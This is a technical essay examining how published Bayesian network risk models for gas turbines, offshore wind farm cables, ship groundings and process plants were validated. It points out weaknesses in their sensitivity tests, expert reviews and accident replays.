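The third axiom also gives odd results here. Potential overspeed and switchboard overload lower the probability of actual overspeed by 10.9 and 11.6 percentage points separately and by 14.4 together. The combined effect is larger, as the axiom requires, but all three changes are in the wrong direction. The axiom as worded fails for the ignition source. An overload alone raises the probability of an ignition source from about 0.01% to 1.74%, but an overload with potential overspeed raises it only to 0.64%. This failure is reasonable because two faults are more likely to trigger a shutdown than one. Influences often offset each other in networks with safety barriers, so an axiom that requires the combined effect always to be larger is too strict for them.

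### Why the sensitivity line is straight

Sensitivity analysis measures how steeply the network's output changes with one of its probabilities, whereas the axioms give only yes-or-no answers. The analyst picks one entry, θ, in a probability table and treats the output as a function of θ, known as the sensitivity function (Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson, 2021, *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package*).

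With no evidence entered, it is always a straight line:

P(output) = αθ + β

This follows from the factorisation, because θ, or its complement 1 − θ, appears at most once in the product for each state of the plant. Adding such products can't create a θ². (If the node has more than two states, the analyst usually rescales the other entries in proportion, and the line stays straight.) In the gas-release network, let θ be the explosion probability after an undetected leak. Then

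P(explosion) = 0.0005θ + 0.000095

and θ = 0.2 gives the familiar 1.95 in 10,000. Two runs of the network are enough to find both constants.

With evidence, the output is a conditional probability, which is one unconditional probability divided by another. Each is linear in θ, so the result is a ratio:

P(output | evidence) = (αθ + β) / (γθ + δ)

For example, the probability that the detector had failed, given an explosion, is 0.0005θ / (0.0005θ + 0.000095). It is 51% at θ = 0.2 and 68% at θ = 0.4. Doubling θ cannot double the probability, because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%. The slope is (αδ − βγ) / (γθ + δ)², so the same parameter can have a large effect under one set of evidence and almost none under another.

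These formulas affect how to interpret an earlier turbine network from the same team. Loughney, Wang and Matellini (2018), in *Utilising Bayesian networks to demonstrate the potential consequences*, modelled a fuel gas leak into the turbine room. The network has 21 nodes, which cover corrosion, structural and control failures, gas detectors, two fuel shut-off systems, and ignition. They used a tool in Hugin, a commercial Bayesian network program, to vary the barriers' probabilities and record the effect on a gas leak as the final consequence.

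Gas detection had the steepest slope, −0.46, so raising the probability of detection by ten percentage points lowered the probability of a leak by 4.6 points. The slopes for the two shut-off systems were −0.23 and −0.16. Loughney and colleagues write that the straight line "further adds to the model verification". But every Bayesian network gives a straight line when no evidence is entered, even one with random numbers in its probability tables. Checking for a straight line can therefore reveal faulty software, but it cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one.

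Errors in the other tables also affect the slope. The −0.46 is the probability of a gas release, 57.85%, multiplied by 0.79, the amount by which detection raises the probability of fuel shut-off. The 57.85% is doubtful. The study's appendix gives a 3.3% probability of an impact on the fuel feed, one of the root causes, but the published release probability can be reproduced only if the impact is certain. With 3.3%, the probability of a release is about 43% and the slope is −0.34. A smaller error in the same table is that its two entries sum to 1.0029 instead of 1. Checking the sums of the tables and recomputing the results from them would have revealed both problems.

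### Errors that a comparison with data would have found

The fuel-gas network has a reversal like the one in the overspeed network. With no evidence entered, the probability of a leak as the final consequence is 64.56%, higher than the 57.85% probability that any gas escapes. When a release is certain, the probability of a leak falls to 39.78%. These figures imply a 98.6% probability of a leak when no gas escapes. The cause is again the detection node, where "No" may mean that the detectors missed the gas or that there was no gas to detect. Loughney and colleagues mention that low detection raises the initial leak figure, but they treat the size of the changes as the important result.

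Loughney and colleagues introduced another error when they filled the larger tables. Historical data gave the probability of a control system failure as 5.8% when the turbine exceeded its capability, 6.1% after a sensor failure and 13.3% after a system defect. They divided each probability by the total to get weights of 0.23, 0.24 and 0.53, then used the weights to fill a table that runs from 6.4% with no cause present to 93.6% with all three. In the finished network, a system defect leads to a control failure 52.3% of the time, about four times the rate in the data.

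Dividing by the total lost the absolute size of the causes' effects, but it kept their order and roughly preserved the ratios between them, so a sensitivity analysis would still rank system defects first. An analyst can find the error by setting "system defect" to 100% and comparing the result with the 13.3% from the records. Loughney and colleagues set it to 100% in a test case and used the result to show that system defects had the largest effect, but they did not compare it with the records.

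They also had data on some outcomes. Their introduction cites a review of more than 550 offshore gas turbines, which recorded 307 hazardous events between 1991 and 2004. About 22% of gas leaks went undetected, and about 60% of those ignited. The network's detectors miss 25% of releases, which is close to the review's 22%. But the network gives an undetected release only a 0.07% probability of igniting, less than 1/800 of the review's 60%.

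The comparison is imperfect because the network covers gas that escapes into the surrounding room, where an ignition source is rare, while the review may include leaks close to hot parts inside the turbine. This difference could explain much of the gap. A user who wants to know how often undetected leaks cause fires still needs to know which figure applies, but the test cases and the slopes would give them no reason to ask.

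### Sensitivity to findings

Loughney and colleagues used Hugin to test sensitivity to parameters, changing a number in a table to see how much an error in it would matter. Their test cases examined sensitivity to findings, which helps an operator decide what to monitor. In these cases, they assumed that an event had happened and observed how the other probabilities changed.

The usual measure of sensitivity to findings is mutual information, the average amount by which learning the state of one node reduces uncertainty about another:

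I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The sum runs over every combination of states, and the result is in bits. It is zero when the two nodes are independent. In the gas-release network, the uncertainty about an explosion is 0.00268 bits. Learning whether there was a leak removes 0.00130 bits of this on average, or 48%, and learning the detector's state removes 0.00024 bits, or 9%.

By this measure, a leak matters about five times as much as the detector. By parameter sensitivity it matters about twice as much, since a 10% increase in the leak probability raises the risk by 10%, while a 10% increase in the probability of detector failure raises it by 4.9%. Operators need the first comparison to choose what to monitor, while analysts need the second to decide which estimate to improve. Parameter sensitivity also covers quantities that no instrument can observe in advance, such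 as the probability that an undetected leak explodes. Much of the predicted risk depends on that probability, so it is worth collecting data on it even though it isn't a node.

The analyst calculates both measures from the network's own tables, so if the tables are wrong, the advice about what to monitor and which data to collect may be wrong too. Collecting the data is a good way to check the tables.

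### Ranges instead of single numbers

An analyst who doubts the single numbers can enter ranges instead. Researchers call a network whose tables hold ranges, or other sets of probabilities, a credal network. Its output is also a range. When there is no evidence and the ranges are independent of each other, the calculation is simple because the output is linear in each entry. The highest and lowest outputs therefore occur when each entry is at either the top or the bottom of its range.

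Suppose the probability of a leak is between 0.005 and 0.017 a year, and the probability that the detector fails is between 0.03 and 0.08. Suppose also that the probability of a leak causing an explosion is between 0.005 and 0.02 if the detector works and between 0.05 and 0.5 if it fails. The expected number of explosions in 10,000 plant-years then ranges from 0.3 to 9.9, so the plant would meet a legal limit of 10 throughout the range.

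This result is stronger than a slope because it covers errors in several entries at once and directly answers the regulator's question. But it depends on the ranges containing the true values and on the diagram being right, since no range in the original tables allows for an arc that the analyst left out. For example, if poor maintenance causes both leaks and detector failures, so that the detector is out of order in 30% of leaks, the highest result becomes 27.9 in 10,000.

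### What the bnmonitor software adds

Leonelli and colleagues suspected that modellers seldom validate Bayesian networks partly because they lack software, so they wrote bnmonitor, a free R package. It calculates sensitivity functions and can also find which changes to the probability tables would produce an output that seems right to the modeller. To raise the gas-release network's result to 3 in 10,000, for instance, the modeller could raise the leak probability from 0.01 to 0.0154, the detector's failure probability from 0.05 to 0.105, or the explosion probability after an undetected leak from 0.2 to 0.41. If a maintenance engineer knows that none of these changes is credible, the expected output was probably wrong. A modeller who simply adopts one of them will make the network match the expected output without giving it any more support.

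The package also measures how much such a change affects the whole network. One measure, the Chan–Darwiche distance, takes the ratio of each complete state's probability after the change to its probability before, then subtracts the logarithm of the smallest ratio from the logarithm of the largest. Dividing the leak probability by ten gives a distance of 2.31, so the odds of any event, given any evidence, can change by a factor of at most e^2.31, or about 10.1. The distance detects this change, which the axioms do not, but calculating it requires both versions of the network, and the result does not show which version describes the plant.

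bnmonitor has a second group of functions that use data. A node monitor goes through the records in order and predicts each from those before it. It adds up the logarithmic scores of the predictions, subtracts the total expected under the model, and divides by the standard deviation. If the model is adequate and there are enough records, the result, Z, behaves like a standard normal variable, so a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 suggests a poor fit.

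Leonelli and colleagues tried the monitors on medical records of 392 women, with nine variables including the result of a diabetes test. The network fitted the records well overall, but its forecasts of the test result became suspect after about the 300th record. A parent–child monitor, which examines one row of a probability table at a time, showed that the suspect forecasts were those for women with low blood glucose and a high body mass index. A safety analyst could use the same method to discover, for example, that a network predicts ignition well when the detector works but badly when it has failed.

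With the gas-release network's tables held fixed, the explosion node would provide little information. In 1,000 plant-years, no explosions would give a Z of −0.4 and one explosion would give 1.8. Both are within ±1.96, and the normal approximation is poor for so few events. The leak node is much more informative. If there were ten leaks in the same period, the original leak probability of 0.01 would give a Z of almost exactly zero, while the version with a probability of 0.001, which passed all three axioms, would give a Z of about 9.

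## An offshore wind farm cable network checked by experts and by one past accident

Loughney and colleagues checked their turbine networks mostly through calculations within the networks themselves. Specialists' opinions and past accidents can add information from outside the model. Tecklenburg and Sill Torres used both to check their wind farm network, which estimates whether a ship's anchor will cut the export cable that carries the farm's electricity towards land. Export cables usually have no backup, so one cut can disconnect the whole farm. They took their checks from the framework with seven types of validity, which lets a modeller claim more than the name of each check suggests.

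### Seven types of validity

Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, borrowed seven types of validity from psychological testing. They had used the judgement of customs managers and operational staff to build a network of how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports, but had no complete data set to test it against. They turned to psychology because it has a similar difficulty with intelligence, which nobody can observe directly.

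They apply the types to four elements of a network: its structure, the division of each node into states (discretisation), the numbers in its probability tables, and the behaviour of the whole network. They recommend testing the behaviour only after the other three. Mistakes in discretisation are easy to overlook. For example, a node whose two states are "above twelve people" and "below twelve people" has no state for exactly twelve.

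| Type | Main question | Example from the airport network |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the network fit into an established body of research? | It should connect with research on terminals, wayfinding and security |
| Face | Do the structure, states and probabilities look as experts expect? | Baggage delivery time should affect the time spent collecting bags by about the right amount |
| Content | Does the network contain all the relevant factors, relationships and states, and no others? | Every factor that regulators consider important should appear |
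| Concurrent | Does part of the network behave like the same part of a related network? | It shares nodes with a customer satisfaction model of the same airport |
| Convergent | How similar is it to networks for similar systems? | It should resemble a network for cargo at a seaport |
| Discriminant | How different is it from networks for other systems? | It should not resemble a model of students' progress through school |
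| Predictive | Does the network's behaviour predict the system's behaviour? | With no passengers, the probability of processing none should be 1 |

A network can have high convergent validity because it shares a mistake with the networks it is compared to. If every published gas-release network treats leaks and detector failures as independent, adding the missing arc for poor maintenance will make a new network more accurate but lower its convergent validity.

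Pitchforth and Mengersen accept that a network seldom passes or fails one of these tests outright, and they judge validity by the evidence accumulated over many tests. This is reasonable when no data exist, but the tests add evidence only if a wrong network would probably have done badly on some of them.

### Experts who judge their own network

Face validity is among the most common checks on expert-built networks, and Pitchforth and Mengersen call it the weakest. Usually, the modeller shows the finished network to the experts who supplied its structure and probabilities and asks whether it looks right. The same experts therefore supply the model and judge it, a fault known as criterion contamination. Pitchforth and Mengersen remark that experts very rarely disagree with their own judgement.

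To remedy this, they suggest dividing the experts into two groups, one to build the network and one to validate it. If there are too few experts, the modeller can give them different parts of the network, or ask them to assess their own answers from a rival's point of view.

A second group of reviewers adds more evidence the more often it would reject a bad network. Suppose, using invented percentages, that outside engineers approve 95% of sound networks and 60% of unsound ones. Their approval multiplies the odds that a network is sound by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If the network's own builders would approve 99% of sound networks and 97% of unsound ones, their approval multiplies those odds by only 1.02. The outside group's advantage shrinks if both groups learned the same things.

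Pitchforth and Mengersen also describe a harder test for experts, the simulation Turing test. The modeller shows a second group of experts several versions of the network and asks them to choose the one that the first group built. They can choose wrongly, which is not possible when they are asked only for approval. For example, the modeller could show an engineer two versions of the gas-release network, one with a leak probability of 0.01 and the other with 0.001. If the engineer cannot tell which is right, the engineer's approval of the original is not evidence about its total risk. A correct choice still shows only that the second group shares the first group's beliefs.

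Software may also influence which checks modellers use. According to *BARD* (2020), which describes a system for building networks in groups, the common packages support validation against data but not a structured expert procedure such as Pitchforth and Mengersen's. BARD adds group discussion as a form of validation, but this can be contaminated in the same way if the members built the network they are discussing.

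### Predictive validity without an outcome

Pitchforth and Mengersen allow a modeller to test predictive validity without an observed outcome, by comparison with "an alternative hypothesised model". Experts might supply this alternative in a walkthrough, or the modeller might draw it from case studies.

If two engineers take the leak probability from the same faulty handbook, their gas-release networks will agree closely, and under this framework that agreement counts towards predictive validity.

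An extreme-conditions test has the same limit as the axioms. It can expose a serious error, such as predicting explosions without gas, but it can't distinguish between the versions of the gas-release network, because they all correctly give an explosion probability of zero when the leak probability is set to zero.

Pitchforth and Mengersen presented the framework as a starting point and left its full application to later work. They took this up in *Applying a validation framework to a working airport terminal model* (Pitchforth, Wu and Mengersen, 2014).

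### How the cable network changed after two interviews

Tecklenburg and Sill Torres described their scenario with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which represents an activity as a set of linked functions, and then translated the description into a Bayesian network. In the original scenario, a ship loses power and drifts in a traffic separation scheme, an area with separate lanes for ships going in opposite directions. The crew drops the anchor to stop the drift, and the anchor accidentally damages a cable.

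They then explained the network node by node to two experts, in conversations of about an hour each, with prepared questions such as "Do the probabilities seem accurate?" The first expert, a former captain with six years' experience, said the scenario was unrealistic from a nautical point of view, so Tecklenburg and Sill Torres rewrote it. In the new version, a ship is under way when human error leaves its anchor unsecured, and the anchor runs out uncontrolled.

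They showed the revised network to the second expert, a researcher in probabilistic modelling who also had six years' experience. This expert suggested adding weather nodes, because poor visibility makes it less likely that another ship will notice the problem.

The first interview was probably the most useful check on this network, because it showed that the sequence of events in the original scenario was implausible. Varying the scenario's probabilities would not have shown this. The two experts also seem to have been independent of the network's builders, as Pitchforth and Mengersen recommend.

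That independence ended when the captain's advice became the network's central scenario. The only later reviewer was a specialist in probability, so no second mariner judged whether the new scenario was realistic. An hour also left little time to check the numbers. A captain can quickly recognise a missing cause, but would find it much harder to say whether an unsecured anchor runs out once in a hundred voyages or once in a thousand.

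### Sensitivity and feature tests

For the sensitivity analysis, Tecklenburg and Sill Torres used a function in GeNIe, a Bayesian network program, that draws a thicker arrow where one node influences another more strongly. They report that, of the three parents of the node "depth of anchor", the length of chain released had the strongest influence. They consider this sensible because an anchor on a short chain cannot reach the seabed. This relationship is almost purely geometric, so a network with badly wrong probabilities of human error would give the same result.

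In the qualitative feature test, they set one node at a time to its best and worst states and recorded the condition of the cable. They kept the setting fixed at night, in spring, on a muddy seabed, with no physical protection for the cable. The table below gives the main results, along with those from a later replay of a real incident.

| Evidence entered in addition to the fixed conditions | Intact | Damaged | Cut |
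|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Ship passes the cable's location | 15% | 33% | 52% |
| Anchor hits the cable | 14% | 33% | 53% |
| Anchor hits the cable, more than one shackle of chain released (replay) | 9% | 35% | 56% |

The third row reverses two labels in the published results. As printed, a cable that the anchor hits is certain to stay intact, and a cable that it misses has a 53% chance of being cut. The mistake seems to be in the printed table, not the network, because the replay sets the same node to "yes" and gives a 91% chance that the cable is damaged or cut. Still, a feature test is meant to catch results that go in the wrong direction, and this one was published without comment.

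In the second row, the network gives a cable an 85% chance of damage or worse once a ship passes its location, almost the same as when an anchor hits it. This needs explaining, because export cables can run for hundreds of kilometres and pass under shipping lanes, where ships routinely cross them without harm. The node may refer only to ships that are already dragging an anchor. That reading fits the baseline, since the figures agree with each other only if the probability of such a passage is about 1% or less. Tecklenburg and Sill Torres do not say whether they intend this meaning, or whether the baseline refers to a voyage, a year or an incident that has already begun. A cable operator would need to know both before comparing the network with a repair log.

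### Replaying the *NewNew Polar Bear* incident

The last check used a real event. The container ship *NewNew Polar Bear* damaged a natural gas pipeline and telecommunication cables under the Baltic Sea on 8 October 2023, according to the Hong Kong charge sheet described in Reuters' *Chinese captain pleads not guilty to damage charge* (2026). Tecklenburg and Sill Torres describe a ship that dropped its anchor at night and dragged it along the seabed for 100 nautical miles. When they entered these circumstances as evidence, the probability of an intact cable fell from a baseline of 99% to 9%, which they call a significant change.

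Most of that change follows from the evidence that the anchor hit the cable, which alone had reduced the probability of an intact cable to 14% in the feature test. The night, the mud, the missing protection and the season were the same fixed conditions as before. The only other new evidence was the chain length, which may account for the remaining five percentage points, although Tecklenburg and Sill Torres also adjusted the network between tests.

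The replay therefore tested only whether the network predicts likely damage when an anchor hits an unprotected cable, a result almost anyone would expect. It is harder to predict whether a ship will lose its anchor, fail to notice, and drag it as far as a cable. The replay could not test that part because the analysts had already entered those events as having happened.

A stricter replay would use only what an observer could have known before the anchor dropped. Those facts are the four fixed conditions, for which the network gives its baseline result, a 99% probability that the cable stays intact. A rare event is improbable beforehand even in a perfect model, so this result does not prove the network wrong. It also does little to support the network, because a network in which anchors never reach cables would have given much the same probability.

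Selection bias is also a problem. The *NewNew Polar Bear* was investigated because something broke. If an anchor crosses a well-buried cable and leaves it working, the crossing may go unreported. An analyst who looks only at reported incidents will therefore find damage in nearly all of them, whether the true probability of damage after a strike is 91% or 30%.

Even without that problem, a single event would carry little weight. The network gave a 91% probability of damage or worse after a strike, only 1.8 times that of a rival network that gave 50%. The score also depends on how the analyst classifies the outcome. If it counts as a cut, the network's logarithmic score is −ln 0.56 = 0.58, much better than the 1.10 from assigning a third to each state. If it counts as damage, the score is −ln 0.35 = 1.05, only slightly better.

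That classification is uncertain because no wind farm cable was involved. The Maritime Executive's *Captain Pleads Not Guilty as China Prosecutes for Baltic Cable Damage* (2026) likewise lists telecom cables and a gas pipeline. A steel pipeline, a slim telecom cable and a heavy power cable will respond differently to an anchor, and the network's final probability table is supposed to describe the power cable. Tecklenburg and Sill Torres do not explain how to apply a result from the other two to a power cable.

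They also entered the season as spring, although the incident happened in October. The error probably made little difference, because season presumably affects the cable through the weather and the chance of a strike, and once the strike is given, its causes no longer affect the result. For the same reason, the replay could not have tested the weather nodes that the second expert recommended.

The incident may also not have been independent of the scenario it was meant to test. It happened ten months before the interviews, and Tecklenburg and Sill Torres cite the former captain as one of their sources for it. He also prompted them to replace the drifting ship with a moving one whose anchor runs out by mistake, which is close to the official account of the *NewNew Polar Bear*. If he had that case in mind, the scenario was partly modelled on the incident and was bound to fit it.

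The cause of the incident is disputed. According to the charge sheet, the captain, Wan Wenguo, was reckless, but Reuters reports that he pleaded not guilty in February 2026. The replay began with the anchor's release and the strike, so its result would have been the same whether the cause was negligence, equipment failure or sabotage.

Tecklenburg and Sill Torres conclude that all four methods are suitable for validating Bayesian networks, except for the weather nodes, where they consider statistical tests and historical records irreplaceable. The rest of the network relies on expert opinion because records of maritime security incidents are scarce. This scarcity explains the choice of methods but does not make up for the missing evidence.

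### A grounding network and a measure for single accidents

Vojković, Kuzmanić Skelin and colleagues (2021), in *The Development of a Bayesian Network Framework with Model Validation*, tried to learn more from each accident by checking whether the network also identifies the cause. Their 30-variable network models groundings of small passenger ships in the Adriatic. Some probabilities came from accident statistics and an earlier safety study, and experts supplied the rest on a scale marked from 0.1 to 0.9. The scale has no mark for a one-in-a-thousand event, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the absolute probabilities.

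They tested the network on two groundings. The *Zlatni Zal* ran aground on the island of Šćedro in April 2017, in good weather and excellent visibility, and investigators blamed the captain's recklessness. The *Cicero* ran aground near the Splitska vrata strait in September 2019, also in good weather, and the accident report attributed it to the judgement of the person steering.

In the first test, Vojković and colleagues entered the conditions from each accident report into the network and recorded the change in the probability of grounding. The probability rose by 2 percentage points for the *Zlatni Zal* and by 22 for the *Cicero*. They conclude that the network would have issued a warning before both accidents.

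But they set no threshold for a warning, and a rise of 2 points is a weak warning. If a network's probabilities are consistent, they average to the baseline over all voyages, so if some conditions lower the risk, others must raise it. If half of all voyages show some rise, a network unrelated to real groundings would pass both tests a quarter of the time. For the *Zlatni Zal*, the evidence also included the crew's situational awareness, which nobody ashore could have known before the investigation.

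The larger rise for the *Cicero* may be due to the ship's location. The evidence included whether the ship was in a "special caution area", one of the two factors to which grounding was most sensitive in this network, and Splitska vrata is listed as one. If that node produced most of the rise, the network would give a similar warning for every ship in the strait, including those that pass through safely.

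#### The divergence measure

The second test works backwards from the accident to its causes. For each factor that the report does not settle, such as fatigue or poor maintenance, the analyst reads the probability of its harmful state three times:

1. before entering any evidence about the accident;
2. after entering the observed conditions, such as weather and time of day;
3. after also entering that the ship ran aground.

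A factor becomes a candidate cause only if its probability rises at both steps. Vojković and colleagues then combine the two changes into one number and select factors for which it exceeds 1. They call this number a Lyapunov-based divergence measure, after the Lyapunov exponent, which describes how fast two nearby states of a changing system move apart. The formula comes from that analogy, but the network does not model time, so the measure reflects only how a factor's probability changes as the analyst adds evidence.

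Requiring a probability to rise at both steps can exclude a real cause. In the gas-release network, suppose an investigator knows there was a leak and wants to know whether the detector had failed. The probability of a failed detector starts at 5% and stays there when the investigator enters the leak, because the two are independent. It rises to 51% when the investigator enters the explosion. The failed detector is the more likely cause, but the measure excludes it because its probability did not rise at the first step.

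The measure selected only navigational error for the *Cicero*. It selected seven factors for the *Zlatni Zal*: loss of control came first, supported by human error, the crew's personal condition, other distractions, the ship's identification system, breakdown and maintenance. Vojković and colleagues call the network's explanatory performance excellent because these results agree with the accident reports.

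The agreement is weaker than it looks, especially for the *Zlatni Zal*. After the observed conditions and the grounding itself were entered, 21 variables remained, and the measure selected seven of them. A random choice of seven would have included human error one time in three. The measure also selected breakdown and maintenance, although the investigators had blamed the captain.

Human error is a safe guess for the cause of a grounding. Vojković and colleagues cite a finding that human factors cause 67.6% of groundings, and they deliberately made these factors prominent in the network. An analyst who blamed human factors for every grounding would be right about both of two randomly chosen cases 46% of the time.

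The journal published two reviewers' reports on the paper. One reviewer asked for more readable figures, a longer conclusion and directions for future research. The other asked for clearer wording, axis labels on several graphs and an additional reference on human error, and recommended acceptance after minor revision. Neither asked for tests on more accidents or on any voyage that ended safely. Two reports on one paper cannot represent the field, but they show that replaying two accidents was enough to publish a paper whose title refers to validation.

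### Why accident replays cannot reveal false alarms

A warning system can fail by missing an accident or by giving a warning before a safe voyage. Accident replays test only for missed accidents, so a system that gave a warning before every voyage would pass all of them.

Suppose one voyage in 10,000 ends in an accident, and a model flags 90% of those voyages and 5% of the safe ones. A million voyages would give these results.

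| | Accident | Safe voyage |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 49,995 |
| No warning | 10 | 949,905 |

Of the model's 50,085 warnings, 90 are right, or about one in 557. For half the warnings to be right, the model could flag no more than about one in 11,000 safe voyages.

Such a model could still be useful. A voyage with a warning is 18 times as dangerous as the average voyage, which might justify an extra lookout but would hardly justify keeping the ship in port, since more than 99.8% of the cancelled voyages would have ended safely. A port authority needs the 5% figure to make that choice, and replaying accidents cannot provide it.

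Replaying two accidents is a weak test even of the 90% figure. A model that catches only half of all accidents has a one in four chance of catching both, and one that catches 22% has about a 5% chance. With a single accident, as in the cable study, a model that catches only 5% of accidents has a 5% chance of passing.

Safe voyages are far easier to collect. By running the model on 1,000 of them, chosen at random, an analyst could estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about 1.5 percentage points. But nobody investigates a safe voyage, so while ships broadcast their positions and weather records are available, the captain's fatigue and the crew's distractions usually go unrecorded.

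Members of the Adriatic group had described this gap a few months before they published the grounding network. Kuzmanić Skelin, Vojković and colleagues (2021), in *Weight of Evidence Approach to Maritime Accident Risk Assessment*, object that networks built from records and knowledge of accidents leave out non-accidents, so their estimates of what influences risk do not warrant enough confidence. For a network of ship collisions, they asked experts to describe safe situations as well as dangerous ones. This provides a comparison for the accidents, but it still comes from the experts' beliefs. If the experts underestimate how often tired captains arrive safely, the network will overestimate the danger of fatigue.

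Counting accidents over a known amount of activity can expose errors in predictions that replays of past accidents miss. In *Assessing the Validity of Navigation Risk Assessments*, Rawson and Brito took the predicted accident rates from 18 risk assessments for British offshore wind farms and compared them with incidents from 2010 to 2019, a period with about 272 project-years of construction and operation. Developers submit these assessments with their planning applications and base them on traffic models and expert judgement.

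The assessments predicted that ships would strike turbines and other fixed structures 1.7 to 16.7 times as often as the record showed. The range is wide because the assessors used broad categories, such as "once in 10 to 100 years", which Rawson and Brito had to convert into numbers. For 38 wind farms, the predictions implied 7 to 67 strikes a year, while the record averaged 2.9. These yearly totals exaggerate the gap somewhat because fewer than 38 farms were active in the earlier years, but the ratio of 1.7 to 16.7 allows for that. Unreported accidents, especially to fishing boats, may explain part of the remaining gap.

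The predictions were closest for the vessels that service the turbines, at 1.0 to 10.1 times the recorded rate. These vessels were involved in 27 of the 29 recorded strikes, so assessors had the most experience with them. For passing commercial ships, the assessments implied between 0.3 and 27 strikes over the whole period, and none occurred. The record rules out the higher figure but is compatible with the lower one, since there is a 74% chance of no strikes when 0.3 are expected. Replaying any one of the 29 recorded strikes would have shown only that a ship near a turbine can hit it, and would not have tested the predicted rates.

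## Process plant networks: an isobutane storage tank and a gas liquefaction plant

Chemical plants record far more small mishaps than wind farms do, so their risk models should be easier to test against events. But process safety researchers may call a network "validated" either because it agrees with another calculation or because its predictions agree with what later happened at a plant.

### An isobutane tank and other comparisons between models

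Yazdi (2019), in *A review paper to examine the validity of Bayesian network*, considers whether a network can combine several experts' judgements of how likely equipment is to fail. Yazdi evaluates the method against the literature and an industrial case, a storage tank for isobutane, which is a flammable gas that plants keep as a liquid under pressure. The paper cites a company report on a fire and explosion at an isobutane tank in 2016. That report could help to show whether the network includes the right causes, but one accident report can't show whether the probabilities are right.

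An analyst can test experts without waiting for tanks to fail by asking them about failure rates that have already been measured, such as that of a common valve. If their combined estimate for valves is ten times too low, there is little reason to trust their estimate for tanks. Without such a test, a consensus shows only that the experts agree or that the analyst has found a way to average their answers.

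*Safety analysis of process systems using Fuzzy Bayesian Network (FBN)* (Zarei, Khakzad and colleagues, 2019) compares a conventional network, which uses single probabilities, with a fuzzy one, which uses probabilities obtained from experts with the help of fuzzy theory. Both use the same inference algorithms. The paper concludes that the fuzzy network gives "more detailed, transparent and realistic results", especially when ranking the root events, the basic failures from which accidents start. Readers can judge the detail from the output, but to judge the realism they would need real-world evidence, such as a list of the failures that actually started accidents, and the abstract cites none.

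*Fuzzy Bayesian estimation and consequence modeling of the domino effects* concerns fires that may spread from one methanol tank to others. It compares a fuzzy network with a bow-tie analysis and concludes that the network is a suitable tool. The network's probabilities are 0.0071472631 for the first level of spread and 0.0090630640 for the second. Nobody knows the chance of a tank fire precisely enough to justify ten decimal places. The second figure is also higher than the first. If a fire can reach the second level only through the first, this is possible only if the second figure is a conditional probability.

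Agreement between a network and a fault tree built from the same inputs is verification, because an error in the inputs affects both results equally. In an invented example, a tank can overfill when its level gauge and its high-level trip, a device that closes the inlet valve, are both out of order. The gauge is assumed to be out of order 10% of the time and the trip 1%. The fault tree joins the two failures with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities to get 0.1%. A network converted from the tree has the same two failures as parents and a table with a 1 where both have failed and a 0 everywhere else, so it also gives 0.1%. If the trip is really out of order 5% of the time, both models still give 0.1%, when the correct figure is 0.5%.

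A disagreement between the two methods can be more useful, because it can expose a mistake in the calculation. Suppose both devices also stop whenever a shared power supply fails, which is 1% of the time. An analyst who treats the two branches of the fault tree as independent gets a probability of about 0.2% that both are stopped. The network gives 1.1%, because it has a single node for the power supply and so accounts for one power failure disabling both devices. Given the inputs, the network is right, and a careful analyst would get the same answer from the tree. But only maintenance records can show how often the power supply fails.

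Analysts often lack such records for tanks. Jiang, Ding and colleagues note in *A novel hybrid methodology for loss of containment accident risk assessment* that identifying and assessing tank failures often depends on experts' subjective judgement.

### A barrier model for a gas liquefaction plant

A liquefaction plant cools natural gas to about −160 °C so that ships can carry it. Rathnayaka, Khan and Amyotte (2011) applied an accident model to such a plant in *SHIPP methodology* and subtitled the second part of the article "Validation with case study". The data are in Rathnayaka's master's thesis, *System Hazard Identification Prediction Prevention (SHIPP) Methodology* (2011).

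The original model combines fault trees with an event tree instead of using a Bayesian network. In the event tree, safety barriers fail one after another. The first barrier should prevent a release, the second its dispersion, the third ignition, and the fourth the escalation of a fire. If the first barrier holds, the event counts as "safe". Otherwise it is a near miss, a mishap, an incident or an accident, depending on how many barriers fail. In January 2009, for example, gas leaked from a valve while workers were using an open flame. The first three barriers failed, but the workers put out the small fire, so Rathnayaka classed the event as an incident.

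Rathnayaka estimated each barrier's failure probability with a fault tree, using equipment databases, handbooks, published studies and some data from the plant. The estimates were 5.27% for release prevention, 6.16% for dispersion, 10.6% for ignition and 2.71% for escalation. Multiplying them, which assumes that the barriers fail independently, gives a probability of about 9 in a million that a deviation from normal operation becomes an accident.

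### The forecast of abnormal events

The plant recorded 98 abnormal events in 2007, or about 8.16 a month. Rathnayaka kept this rate fixed and compared it with the events of 2008 and 2009. The comparison was retrospective, but it was an out-of-sample test because the rate came only from the 2007 data.

| Months from January 2008 | Predicted events | Observed events | Observed / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
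| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 24 | 21 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 33 | 67 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 98 | 118 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 122 | 157 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 131 | 204 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 196 | 324 | 1.7 |

The gap of 20 events in 2008 could easily be due to chance. Even if the true rate had not changed, the difference between two yearly counts of about 98 would have a standard deviation of about 14. In 2009 the plant recorded 206 events, more than twice the forecast, which chance cannot explain.

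Rathnayaka concludes that the model predicts better over short periods than long ones, but the largest percentage error came after only four months. In April 2008 the plant recorded 46 events against a forecast of eight. In the other eleven months of that year it recorded 72 against a forecast of 90, so the yearly total looks accurate partly because the errors offset each other. April 2009 had 47 events. Rathnayaka noticed the pattern but had not yet established its cause. The forecast assumes a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant rate. Such a process would almost never produce as many events in a month as either April had.

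The forecast also did not use the barriers or the fault trees, and could be reproduced by dividing the 2007 total by twelve. It counted a loose valve cover and a gas fire together, so even a perfect forecast would not have tested whether the model predicts accidents.

Rathnayaka made another forecast from the first ten months of 2009, predicting 22 events for November with a standard deviation of 5. The plant recorded 19. The prediction was close, but it is again just the average of the earlier months. The input data are also uncertain, because the thesis lists 83 events for April 2009 in one chapter and 47 in another. Rathnayaka also calculated an expected wait of 717 days until the next accident, although the plant had just had two in ten months. The record ends in December 2009, which is too early to test that figure.

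### Comparing the barriers with the plant's record

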